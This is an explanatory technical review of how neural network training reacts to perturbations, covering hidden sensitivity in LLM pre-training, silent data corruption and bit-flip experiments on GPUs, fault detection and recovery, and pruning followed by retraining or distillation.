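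In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 76.8 million weights for 5,000 steps. At step 2,000 they copied the model, changed the copy's weights by one part in 100,000, and continued training both on the same batches. After 200 more steps, the two models' most likely next word or word fragment differed in 35.7% of cases, and only 0.8% of the texts they generated were identical. Their validation loss was almost the same. On a sample of 200 questions about everyday physical situations, 28 answers differed between the models, but accuracy was 56.0% for both.

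This may not show up in the loss because many predictions are near-ties. In a near-tie, a tiny change in the probabilities switches which word is most likely but hardly affects the average loss. In generated text, one changed word becomes part of the input for every later word, so it can alter the rest of the passage.

A small perturbation to Adam's running averages had about as large an effect as one to the weights. It changed the model's predictions, but the loss still recovered. This is a partial exception to Rohin Shah's remark that changing any variable other than the parameters would probably break the program.

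Training was most sensitive to the change some way in, rather than at the start. The change at step 2,000 left 27% disagreement after 1,000 further steps, while the same change at step 4,000 left about 1%. In two repeat runs with other seeds, the sensitive checkpoints were at steps 1,500 and 3,500. Liu and colleagues propose a score for finding such checkpoints, but the step size at the time of the change predicted the later separation better, with a correlation of 0.98 over ten checkpoints. When they continued the pre-training of OLMo-1B with a peak step size 40 times smaller, disagreement was about 2.3%. This fits the step-size explanation, although the model and data were also different.

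Step size can't explain the pattern in ResNet-20, where sensitivity to small weight changes fell while the step size was still rising. The two experiments probably measure different things. Liu and colleagues followed the copies for at most 2,000 steps and did not measure barriers, so the copies may have stayed in the same region while their answers diverged.

A version of the OLMo experiment with a different optimizer did show something like the short burst of growth that would be invisible over a whole run. A combined measure of the difference in weights and optimizer state rose from one millionth to between 0.02 and 0.07 in three steps. After 200 steps, the copies' updates differed by 6% to 9% whether the original change was one millionth or a hundred times larger.

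Liu and colleagues also tried to suppress the sensitivity by taking smaller steps and damping Adam's averages during the sensitive periods. This cut disagreement after the change at step 2,000 from 35.7% to 0.83%, and 88.3% of the generated texts matched, but it also raised the final validation loss by 0.11. Choosing the periods by gradient size instead of their score reduced disagreement just as much, to 0.76%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the damping rather than its timing.

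## Hardware faults in language model training

Faulty chips also change the numbers in a training run, but nobody chooses when, where or by how much. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, and training continues with that result. Computer memory has error-correcting codes, which use extra bits to detect most errors in stored data. These codes don't check arithmetic, so a processor can multiply two numbers wrongly without reporting an error.

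Developers train large language models on thousands of processors at once, usually graphics processors (GPUs). Each group of GPUs computes a gradient on its own share of the batch, and the program combines these gradients before updating the weights. A wrong number on one GPU can therefore affect the whole model.

### How often it happens

*Gemini* (2023) reports that Google expected silent data corruption to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta attributed six of them, about one every nine days, to silent data corruption, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025).

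More recent figures are similar or higher. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs in which silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of all interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped to values above ten million.

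These counts include only the errors that somebody noticed, so the true rate is probably higher.

The errors also tend to recur. All the incidents that Lei and colleagues found came from permanent defects, although a defective GPU didn't fail every time. When they ran the same small training program 50 times on one of these GPUs, only one run had a different loss. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) adds that defects often appear as chips age and that the errors they cause depend heavily on the data, so a GPU can pass general stress tests and still fail in training. This matters for recovery because the bound of Qiao and colleagues covers only errors that eventually stop, and errors from a defective chip may continue until someone removes the chip.

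### Flipping bits on purpose

Real faults are too rare and irregular for most experiments, so Xia and colleagues injected artificial ones into healthy runs. They used two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and NanoChat-GPT-124M, named after their numbers of weights in millions. Both are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar blocks. In each block:

1. Normalization rescales the incoming numbers to a standard size.
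2. Attention lets each word draw on earlier ones. It computes a query, a key and a value for every word, each of which is a list of numbers. The match between one word's query and another word's key determines how much of the other word's value it takes.
3. After another normalization, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each word separately.
4. The block adds the results of attention and the MLP to a running total, the residual stream, which continues to the next block.

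In each run, Xia and colleagues chose one of these outputs in one block. At 1% of the training steps, on only one of the processors, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 randomly chosen numbers in that output. They did not edit the stored weights, the optimizer state or the data. The SmolLM2 runs covered steps 1,222 to 2,035 and the NanoChat runs covered steps 955 to 1,907, so each run had about eight to ten faulty steps. Xia and colleagues then divided the largest and final loss deviations by the noise floor.

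The faults ranked differently by jump in loss than by final deviation. Errors in the values, the MLP, the normalization and the output of the whole block caused the largest jumps in loss. These jumps faded during later clean steps, but only partly for normalization errors, which were among the more harmful at the end of the run. Errors in the queries and keys caused only small jumps but left the largest final deviation.

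The pattern in SmolLM2 held when Xia and colleagues moved the faults to a different block, corrupted 1% of each output instead of a fixed count, or cut the share of faulty steps to 0.1%. That share is about one step in a run of 814, so a single faulty step may be enough to have a lasting effect.

The runs covered only about 800 to 950 steps, so it is unclear how long the deviations caused by faults last. Because faults occurred roughly every 100 steps, the last one may have left little time to recover before the run ended. The comparison between parts of the block is still fair, since the faults followed the same schedule in each run, but a deviation that looks permanent here might disappear over a full training run.

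### Why errors in queries and keys are hard to see

Attention turns the matches between queries and keys into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score for word $i$, and $p_i$ is its share. The output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares. Suppose that three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and values of 1, 2 and 3:

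| Corrupted number | Shares | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.42 |
| Third key, so that its score rises from 0 to 200 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| Third value, which rises from 3 to 3,000 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 271 |

The proposed mechanism for a faulty query or key has four steps:

1. The error changes the scores, perhaps enormously.
2. The softmax limits the damage, because each share must lie between 0 and 1. The output is wrong but has an ordinary size.
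3. Adding the output to the residual stream dilutes the error further, so the loss barely changes.
4. The model has drawn on the wrong words, however, so the gradient adjusts the weights for the wrong computation, and this affects later training.

A corrupted value skips the softmax and enters the residual stream as an abnormally large number. This raises the loss sharply but also makes the fault easy to detect.

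Xia and colleagues checked the second and third steps by measuring the relative error after each later computation. Errors in the queries and keys did shrink strongly at the softmax and the residual stream. They inferred the fourth step from the final loss and didn't trace how the altered attention changed the weights, so it remains uncertain why these errors should outlast the more visible ones.

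### Why gradient size matters in the backward pass

The forward pass computes the model's predictions and loss, and the backward pass computes the gradient. The location of a fault mattered much less in the backward pass, where errors in most of the gradients that Xia and colleagues tested led to similarly large deviations.

The size of the gradients mattered more, because of the way computers store numbers. Language model training often uses a 16-bit format called bfloat16, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two) and seven for the remaining digits. The format stores the exponent as the power plus 127. Flipping the bit worth $2^j$ in this stored value multiplies the number by $2^{2^j}$ if the bit was 0, and divides it by the same amount if it was 1.

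| Gradient | Exponent code | Code in binary | Effect of flipping the bit worth 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{-20}$, about 0.000001 | 107 | 01101011 | Multiplies the gradient by 65,536 |
| $2^{-5}$, about 0.03 | 122 | 01111010 | Divides the gradient by 65,536 |

Small gradients have zeros in their high exponent bits more often, so a random flip in these bits is more likely to enlarge them. An enlarged gradient distorts the update, while one that shrinks to almost nothing only loses its contribution to that step.

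Xia and colleagues therefore multiply the loss by $2^{15}$ before the backward pass, which makes every gradient 32,768 times larger, and divide the gradients by the same number before the update. This turns the first row of the table into the second without changing the update. They tested nine scaling factors on two other models. The damage they predicted from the exponents correlated with the actual damage at 0.87 in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.65 in Llama 3.2-1B, though the second correlation could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07).

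### Real faulty machines

Artificial faults may not resemble real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) criticizes earlier software experiments for relying on hypothetical corruption patterns. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by using 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, using a compiler that fixed the order of operations, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

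Researchers first trained a model with the size and design of Llama 3 8B, which has about eight billion weights, for 2,500 steps. Each faulty machine had nearly the same loss as its healthy partner, but their weights drifted apart. One faulty machine produced no errors until step 450, after which its weights also began to drift quickly. The weights drifted at about the same speed on most machines, even though some made far more errors than others. In a separate test that reset the weights to the healthy ones after every step, the largest error was only 5.1% of the gradient's length.

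This suggests the errors start the separation and training then enlarges it. Kwok and colleagues saw the same thing in fine-tuned image classifiers, where perturbations of very different sizes led to about the same final distance. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models were converging to different minima, but that can't be established from weight distance. They didn't measure barriers, and the runs stopped after 2,500 steps of a 100,000-step schedule. The models could have been far apart in the same region, like the ones Speck and Shepard trained on slightly different data.

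Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an existing language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On most faulty machines, it became about as accurate as on a healthy one. Training on these machines changed its answers no more than shuffling the training data differently would have.

On the CosmosQA dataset, the loss spiked on several faulty machines. When the spike came in the middle of the run, further training brought the loss back down and the final model worked well. On one machine, the spike came near the end, and the final model had an accuracy of zero, compared with 91% for the model trained on the healthy machine. Recovery therefore depended on whether enough of the run remained after the spike.

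Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, compared training on 12 faulty machines with training on a healthy one for 5,000 steps. With a moderate step size, the worst machine's final loss was only 0.17% above the healthy machine's. With a step size ten times larger, the healthy machine did slightly better than before, but five faulty machines did clearly worse and training diverged on one.

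The danger came mostly from the warm-up. When the faulty machines continued with the large step size from a healthy machine's checkpoint at step 2,000, just after the warm-up, the worst loss was only 0.05% higher. But with different optimizer settings, five machines again did clearly worse even when they started from a checkpoint at step 3,000, although training on the healthy machine was stable throughout that period.

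### Short spikes and lost progress

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits inside the GPU's matrix multiplications, using models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. In early tests on the smallest model, only flips in the exponent bits measurably affected the loss.

Faults in the forward pass caused at most small spikes in the loss, which disappeared immediately. Some raised attention scores to as much as $10^{20}$ without much effect on the final loss. Faults in the backward pass were more serious. The gradient norm, normally about 2, jumped to between 100 and $10^{19}$, and the loss rose in bumps that took time to subside. In every case, the weights moved away from those of the clean run, even when the loss was normal.

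Altenbernd and colleagues found mild effects from forward-pass faults, whereas Xia and colleagues found lasting damage from errors in queries and keys. This difference may partly reflect how small a change in loss each study could detect. Altenbernd and colleagues compared the loss with that of runs from ten different sets of starting weights, which varied by about 0.006. Xia and colleagues could detect much smaller deviations because the losses of their clean runs differed by less than 0.0005 at the end.

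The damage also depends on gradient clipping, which most language model training uses. If the length of the whole gradient exceeds a limit $\tau$, the program multiplies the gradient by $\tau/\|g\|$ to bring it back to the limit. Altenbernd and colleagues describe three outcomes:

- If a fault makes the gradient very large but finite, clipping prevents a huge step. But the corrupted entries still dominate its direction, and they remain in the optimizer's running averages afterwards.
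- If the length becomes infinite, the factor is zero, and so is the clipped gradient. The optimizer moves on momentum alone for that step, and the run loses one batch of data.
- Without clipping, Adam's average of squared gradients can become infinite. Adam divides by the square root of this average, so the affected weights stop moving. They can't recover, because an infinite average stays infinite however long it decays.

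The last outcome fits Shah's remark that changing a variable other than the parameters will probably break gradient descent. The weights may be good, but training no longer improves them.

A model also needs time to recover between faults. Altenbernd and colleagues trained the smallest model for 1,000 steps and repeated one harmful fault at different rates. The final loss was 7.38 with a fault at every step, 4.77 with one in ten steps, 4.33 with one in a hundred, and 4.30 with one in a thousand, the same as in clean runs. A one-step fault at step 500 had no measurable effect on the final loss, but one that lasted nine steps raised it by about 0.05.

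They then trained all three models for 10,000 steps, with backward-pass faults that occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps each. They also tried a version that repeated any step with a suspicious update.

| Model size | Clean loss | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
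| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without the repeated steps, training didn't collapse, but it fell behind. After 10,000 steps, the loss was about what a clean run had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. Each run had about 100 faults, so each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps on average. This was a stress test with a far higher fault rate than real training, so the results don't predict how a real run would do.

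### Amplified gradients and an outside controller

*Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, January 2026) describes a test in which one short, severe disturbance damaged training. Or trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 250 steps and multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten steps, starting at step 120. He repeated this with 20 random seeds, and with a small transformer that predicted the next character of a text.

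Without intervention, the loss of Or's image classifier jumped and then recovered slowly, at a speed that varied widely between seeds. Its overall weight size rose and stayed high for the rest of the run. The optimizer, AdamW (a version of Adam), probably contributed to the slow recovery because it scales its steps using a running average of squared gradients, in which an old contribution normally takes about 700 steps to halve. If the gradients otherwise stayed about the same size, this average would have made the steps dozens of times too short until the end of the run.

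Next, Or added a controller outside the optimizer. After each proposed step, it measures the loss on 16 fixed examples and compares it with a running average from earlier accepted steps. If the loss is too high, the controller rejects the step and restores the last accepted weights and optimizer state. With the controller, the loss rose less and recovered faster in both models, and the classifier's weights returned to their normal size.

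The paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, and its runs continue for only 120 steps after the disturbance, which is too few to tell whether the uncontrolled runs would have recovered fully. The test shows only that the controller can handle a large, obvious disturbance, which is much easier to detect than most silent corruption.

### Repeating a step or reloading a checkpoint

Detecting small errors requires a more sensitive system. Xia and colleagues built one that computes the queries and keys twice and compares the results. It also checks for abnormal growth in the residual stream, rescales the gradients and repeats any step that triggers an alarm. They tested it on Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B with 813 faults over 814 steps.

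The unprotected runs finished with losses 0.017 and 0.023 above the clean ones when each fault corrupted ten numbers, and diverged when each corrupted 100,000. The protected runs finished within 0.0007 of the clean loss in every case. Repeating only the steps where the loss spiked barely helped with the smaller faults and left the loss about 0.12 higher with the larger ones.

The full system didn't have to catch every error. In a separate test, the residual-stream monitor detected only 17 of 48 small faults in Llama and 7 of 48 in Qwen, so training probably absorbed many of the errors the monitor missed.

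Altenbernd and colleagues and Xia and colleagues both switched off their artificial faults when repeating a step, but on a defective GPU the repeat could also go wrong. Repeating a step also helps only if the program detects the error before making further updates based on it. Pei and colleagues trained a large model on a faulty machine and skipped every step that produced an invalid number, but training still diverged after 1,500 steps. The gradients had started to grow out of control before the first invalid number appeared.

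Developers repeat suspicious steps both to repair the run and to find the faulty chip. In earlier large runs at Google, this could take many hours, and engineers had to reload a checkpoint and redo many steps that might have been corrupted. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a faster method that immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums (short summaries of the intermediate results) to find the faulty chip.

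ByteDance's system, which Lei and colleagues designed, checks computations during training and adds less than 1% to the training time. When it confirms an error, engineers can restart from the previous checkpoint. In one incident on about 10,000 GPUs, the loss and gradient length spiked while the faulty GPU was in use, but not when training resumed without it. The comparison covers only about 40 steps, too few to show whether the run would eventually have recovered with the faulty GPU still in place.

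## Pruning followed by retraining

Engineers prune weights from networks to save memory and computation, and they usually train the smaller network further to regain lost accuracy. The pruned weights stay at zero during this training, whereas weights changed by a chip error can still move to any value.

### Deleting weights and retraining the rest

The standard cycle is to train a network to completion, prune it and retrain it. Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights anywhere in the network. Structured pruning deletes whole neurons or filters (the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer slides across an image), which makes the network faster on ordinary hardware. Some researchers instead delete the neurons associated with one chosen concept to see whether the network relearns it.

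During retraining, a mask keeps the deleted weights at zero. The mask $m$ is a list with a 0 for every deleted weight and a 1 for every other, and the program multiplies the weights by it after each step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = m \odot (\theta_t - \eta\, g_t)$$

Suppose a network computes $w_1x + w_2x$ and the correct output is $3x$. Training ends at $(w_1, w_2) = (2.8, 0.2)$, where the loss is zero. Pruning the second weight changes the output to $2.8x$, and retraining then raises $w_1$ to 3, which brings the loss back to zero. The weights add up to 3 everywhere on the straight line from $(2.8, 0.2)$ to $(3, 0)$, so the loss is zero along the whole line and the network has returned to the same zero-loss region, although the second weight remains pruned.

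Retraining can compensate for a pruned weight when a remaining weight has the same effect on the output. If the network instead computes $w_1a + w_2b$ for two unrelated inputs $a$ and $b$, and $w_2$ is pruned, no value of $w_1$ can replace the missing $b$, and the loss stays higher no matter how long the network is retrained. Larger networks can also regain their accuracy in a different region of weight space.

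### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

Pruned networks are usually hard to train from random weights. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) proposed that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that can reach full accuracy when trained alone. In a network for MNIST, a subnetwork with 3.6% of the weights did as well as the full network, provided that each weight started from its original random value. With new random values, accuracy began to fall when 21.1% of the weights were left.

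Frankle and colleagues use a version of the method that can also return the weights to a later checkpoint. They call it iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Train a network with random starting weights for $k$ steps and save its weights.
2. Continue training to the end.
3. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Rewind the surviving weights to their saved values from step $k$.
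5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is small enough, then train it one last time.

Removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round leaves a share $0.8^n$ after $n$ rounds, or about 11% after ten. The two ImageNet networks were instead pruned in a single round to save computation.

In this procedure, the experimenter finishes a run, uses its endpoint to choose which weights to delete, and then goes back to an early checkpoint. The mask therefore contains information from the end of training that an ordinary damaged run would not have, so this isn't quite the perturbation Flint had in mind.

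A pruning mask can contain substantial information about the task. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found masks that gave untrained networks an accuracy of 86% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives about 10%. Choosing which weights to delete can thus achieve part of what training does. In toy models, *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) defines a lottery ticket as a mask together with the initial values of the weights, so the mask alone is not enough.

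### When the pruned network matches the full one

The original result did not extend easily to larger networks. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, deleted 80% of the convolutional weights of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, then retrained it from either its original starting values or new random ones. The original values helped only with a small initial step size of 0.01, where they gave 90.9% accuracy and the new ones gave 89.7%. With the usual step size of 0.1, both gave a higher accuracy of about 91.8%.

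Frankle and colleagues connected this to SGD noise. They pruned several networks heavily, rewound them to the start of training, and measured how far their accuracy fell below that of the full networks. They then rewound to later steps to find when the pruned networks became stable to SGD noise.

| Network | Accuracy gap when rewound to the start | Pruned network becomes stable at | Full network becomes stable at |
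|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.1 points | the start | the start |
| ResNet-20 | 3.2 points | step 500 | step 2,000 |
| VGG-16 | 2.8 points | step 1,000 | step 1,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.4 points | epoch 5 | epoch 18 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4 points | epoch 6 | epoch 28 |

In this test, ResNet-20 kept 16.8% of its weights and VGG-16 kept 1.5%. The pruned networks matched the accuracy of the full ones when rewound to about step 500 for ResNet-20 (0.8% of training) and step 1,000 for VGG-16 (1.6%). The two pruned ImageNet networks also matched the accuracy of their full versions when rewound to about the point where they became stable.

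Rewinding too far made the networks worse at fitting the training data as well as at classifying new images. After heavy pruning, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 could reach zero training error only when rewound to a later step.

A lower learning rate or a long warm-up made pruned versions of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 stable and accurate from the start. Frankle and Carbin had earlier chosen these settings because they improved accuracy, but the settings also removed the barriers. This doesn't prove that stability causes the accuracy. In LeNet, subnetworks with randomly chosen weights had only a slight barrier but fell short of full accuracy, so at least in that network, having little or no barrier was not enough.

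*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) still describes rewinding to shortly after the start of training as necessary for this method to work in deeper networks.

### How much a network can lose

Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 at many levels of pruning. They counted a pruned network as matching if its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the full network's.

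| Weights kept in ResNet-20 | Weights kept in VGG-16 | Which pruned networks match |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | More than 16.8% | Even those with randomly chosen weights |
| 80% to 13.4% | 16.8% to 1.2% | Only those chosen by iterative magnitude pruning |
| Less than 13.4% | Less than 1.2% | None, at any rewinding step tested |

In the top row, the network has so much spare capacity that almost any subnetwork is good enough. Recovery is easy, but it gives little evidence about whether training returns to a particular solution. In the middle row, recovery depends on which weights the experimenter keeps and, for most of the range, on rewinding to a late enough step. In the bottom row, rewinding to a stable point still lowers the error, but not to the full network's level.

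The percentages depend heavily on the size of the network. At its limit of 13.4%, ResNet-20 keeps about 37,000 of its 274,000 weights, while VGG-16 at 1.2% keeps about 176,000 of its 14.7 million. VGG-16 is more than 50 times larger than ResNet-20, but its smallest pruned version that matches the full network's accuracy is only about five times larger than ResNet-20's. A claim that training recovers from the loss of 90% of the weights should therefore be reported with the size of the network and the difficulty of the task.

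### Returning to the same region

These experiments compare two copies with the same mask. In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022), Paul, Chen and colleagues measured barriers between the endpoints of successive pruning rounds to find out whether a pruned network returns to the region of its less pruned predecessor. The straight-line test still works because a pruned network is a point in the original weight space, with zeros in some positions.

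They pruned a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round. They counted two trained networks as connected if the barrier in test error between them was smaller than the normal variation between training runs. At higher levels of pruning, the networks from successive rounds were connected if and only if both matched the full network's test error. When they rewound the weights to the start of training, or to a step that was still too early, the networks from successive rounds neither matched the full network nor were connected to each other.

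As the network shrinks, the relation between pruning and retraining changes:

- In the early rounds, deleting 20% of the weights barely matters. The pruned network is still in the region of the previous endpoint before any retraining.
- In later rounds, deleting the weights moves the network out of that region, but the retrained network ends up back inside it.
- Once pruning has gone too far, the retrained network also ends outside the region, and it no longer matches the full network's accuracy.

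The middle case comes closest to a return after damage, although retraining starts from the rewound checkpoint instead of the damaged endpoint. After the first pruning, however, the full and pruned networks may lie in different regions because the full network is not yet stable at the rewinding step. The first pruned network still matches the full one because it keeps 80% of the weights and many good solutions are available.

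On ImageNet, each matching endpoint was connected to the next, but there was a barrier between the earliest and the last. The effect was more extreme in the ResNet-18. These networks drift a little in every round, so a return in each round does not amount to a return overall.

Paul and colleagues explain the pruned network's return to the same region by the robustness of training to perturbation at the rewinding step. Applying a new mask to the checkpoint is a single perturbation of the weights. They measured its length, perturbed another copy by the same length in a random direction, and trained both to the end. At every pruning level that produced a matching network, both copies finished in the same region as the unperturbed copy.

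Kwok and colleagues found that random perturbations are a mild test of a partly trained network. Partly trained networks also withstood actual pruning, but the ImageNet result covers only the later part of training. Rewinding worked there from step 5,000 of 15,970, when the warm-up ended and almost a third of the run was over.

There is also some evidence that retraining can return a network to a similar function. Paul and colleagues describe an experiment by another group that pruned a network gradually during training, applied the resulting mask to an early checkpoint and retrained. The retrained network was linearly connected to the gradually pruned one and computed a similar function. This doesn't establish a return to the full network's behaviour, because both networks had the same mask and the gradually pruned one did not match the full network's accuracy.

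### Why pruning works better in small rounds

Deleting 90% of the weights at once usually does more harm than deleting them over many rounds. Paul and colleagues explain this with the geometry of a bowl-shaped minimum. If a rise of $\varepsilon$ in the loss is acceptable, the weights can move up to $r_i = \sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda_i}$ from the minimum along a direction with curvature $\lambda_i$. Retraining can succeed near that minimum only if the region where the loss rises by at most $\varepsilon$ contains a network with the required zeros.

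If the $D$ remaining weights move a distance $R$ when some of them drop to zero, the largest share that an engineer can safely delete is approximately

$$f_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{D}\sum_i \frac{r_i^2}{R^2 + r_i^2}$$

If every $r_i$ equals 1 and pruning moves the weights by a distance $R = 1$, the limit is 50%. If the curvature is four times higher, every $r_i$ is halved and the limit drops to 20%. Pruning more weights increases $R$, which also lowers the limit.

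The curvature rises as the networks shrink, so the share of weights that can be safely removed falls each round. The formula predicted fairly well when deleting random weights would stop working. Magnitude pruning did slightly better than predicted, because the formula treats the removed weights as randomly chosen, while small weights tend to lie along flatter directions of the loss.

The theory also suggests deleting more weights in the early rounds and fewer later. With this rule, Paul and colleagues pruned their ResNet-18 to 9% of its weights in seven rounds instead of eleven.

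### Fine-tuning and two kinds of rewinding

Most engineers want a small, accurate network and don't care whether it could have trained from an early checkpoint. Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, therefore compared three ways to retrain after pruning. For example, their ResNet-50 originally trained for 90 epochs, and the step size fell in stages from 0.4 to 0.0004. Retraining it for 60 epochs would work as follows:

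| Method | Weights at the start of retraining | Step size during retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Final values | 0.0004 throughout |
| Weight rewinding | Values from epoch 30 | Repeats the last 60 epochs, from 0.04 down to 0.0004 |
| Learning-rate rewinding | Final values | Repeats the last 60 epochs, from 0.04 down to 0.0004 |

Fine-tuning and learning-rate rewinding both continue from the damaged network, so they are closer than weight rewinding to recovery in Flint's sense.

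Renda and colleagues tested image classifiers and a translation model with 165 million weights. Both kinds of rewinding beat fine-tuning when retraining lasted between 25% and 90% of the original training time, and learning-rate rewinding was at least as accurate as weight rewinding. Repeated pruning with learning-rate rewinding produced a ResNet-50 with about a sixth of its original weights and no loss of accuracy. Whether a pruned network recovers can therefore depend as much on the learning rate used in retraining as on the pruning itself.

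Pruning a network to about 17% of its weights takes eight rounds if each round removes 20% of the remaining weights. Each round repeats the full training time, so the total was 810 epochs instead of 90. Accuracy mostly levelled off after retraining for about half the original time, so shorter retraining would lose little accuracy.

Renda and colleagues did not investigate why larger steps help. Paul and colleagues suggest that larger steps let the weights spread out again after pruning, which creates new small weights that the next round can delete safely. After fine-tuning, few small weights are left, so the next round has to delete larger ones. But in their comparison, Paul and colleagues also switched off weight decay for fine-tuning, which could by itself leave fewer small weights.

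### Training the small network from scratch

A pruned network that regains its old accuracy may not have kept anything useful from the original. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave pruned networks new random weights and trained them from scratch, either for the same number of epochs as the large network or for longer, because each training step takes less computation. The ImageNet accuracies below are percentages.

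| Network and pruning | Before pruning | Fine-tuned | From scratch, same epochs | From scratch, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, with some filters deleted | 73.31 | 72.56 | 72.77 | 73.03 |
| ResNet-50, with 60% of convolutional weights deleted individually | 76.15 | 76.09 | 73.69 | 74.91 |

The first row is typical of their results for structured pruning. They concluded that the smaller network's architecture mattered more than its inherited weights, which gave no advantage over random ones. For unstructured pruning on ImageNet, training from scratch mostly fell short of fine-tuning, so the surviving weights were more useful than random ones.

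The conclusion of Liu and colleagues about structured pruning has not held up well. They fine-tuned with the smallest step size of the original training, and *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) showed that a better schedule makes the pruned ResNet-34 more accurate than one trained from scratch. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) also found that fine-tuning generally gives higher accuracy than training from scratch, by a wide margin on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues' control, training a network of the same size from random weights, is still worth running. If that network reaches the original accuracy, the pruned network's recovery is weak evidence that retraining returned it to its earlier solution.

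### Temporary deletion as useful noise

Pruning can also leave a network better than it was. Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, deleted filters from image classifiers at several points during training. They defined the instability of each deletion as the share of accuracy that it destroyed immediately:

$$\text{instability} = \frac{a_{\text{before}} - a_{\text{after}}}{a_{\text{before}}}$$

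The instability of a deletion is the fraction of accuracy it removes, so a drop from 80% to 40% is an instability of 0.5. Deletions with higher instability were associated with higher final test accuracy, and the correlation between stability and final accuracy was −0.73 for VGG11 and −0.43 for ResNet18. Accuracy fell steeply when the largest filters were deleted, but within a few epochs it was higher than before the deletion.

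Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether pruning had to be permanent to help. They set the largest filters of VGG11 to zero for 50 batches and then let them train again. The final accuracy was about the same as with permanent pruning. Adding random numbers to the weights for 1,105 batches, about three epochs, also raised accuracy substantially. The researchers conclude that pruning helps because it disturbs the network while it learns, and that having fewer weights isn't essential.

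The main experiments used small classifiers without random crops, where there was more room for improvement. The pattern also appeared among pruned ResNets under standard training, but not when the disruption was too great. Raising the total share of deleted weights in ResNet18 from 46% to 59% removed the advantage of deleting the largest filters over deleting the smallest. In this setting, the perturbed run reaches a better test accuracy than the undisturbed one, so "return" understates the recovery in loss and does not indicate whether the network came back to the same region of weight space.

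### Pruned language models

In large language models, repeating the whole training after each round of pruning is too expensive. Developers usually prune once or a few times and then use distillation, in which the pruned model learns to imitate the original. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), about a Polish language model, describes a widely used recipe called Minitron. For each position in the text, the original model gives probabilities $p_i$ for the possible next words or word fragments, the pruned one gives $q_i$, and the loss is

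$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The retraining loss compares the pruned model's next-word probabilities with the original model's, and is zero only when they are identical. If the original gives two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the pruned model gives both 0.5, the loss is about 0.08. The loss does not depend on which word came next in the training text. This retraining therefore aims to restore the original model's function, whereas ordinary retraining only rewards correct predictions.

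According to *Bielik-Minitron-7B*, Minitron makes models two to four times smaller using less than 3% of the original pre-training data. The smaller models score up to 16% higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than models of the same size trained from scratch. This is the opposite of what Liu and colleagues reported for image classifiers, although the pruned models also benefit from all the training that went into the original.

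Retraining on less than 3% of the original training data can still take a lot of text. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that NVIDIA made the model's base version by deleting layers and distilling on about 120 billion tokens (words or word fragments). It then narrowed the remaining layers and distilled on about 360 billion more. A final stage of about 2.5 billion tokens taught the model to handle long texts.

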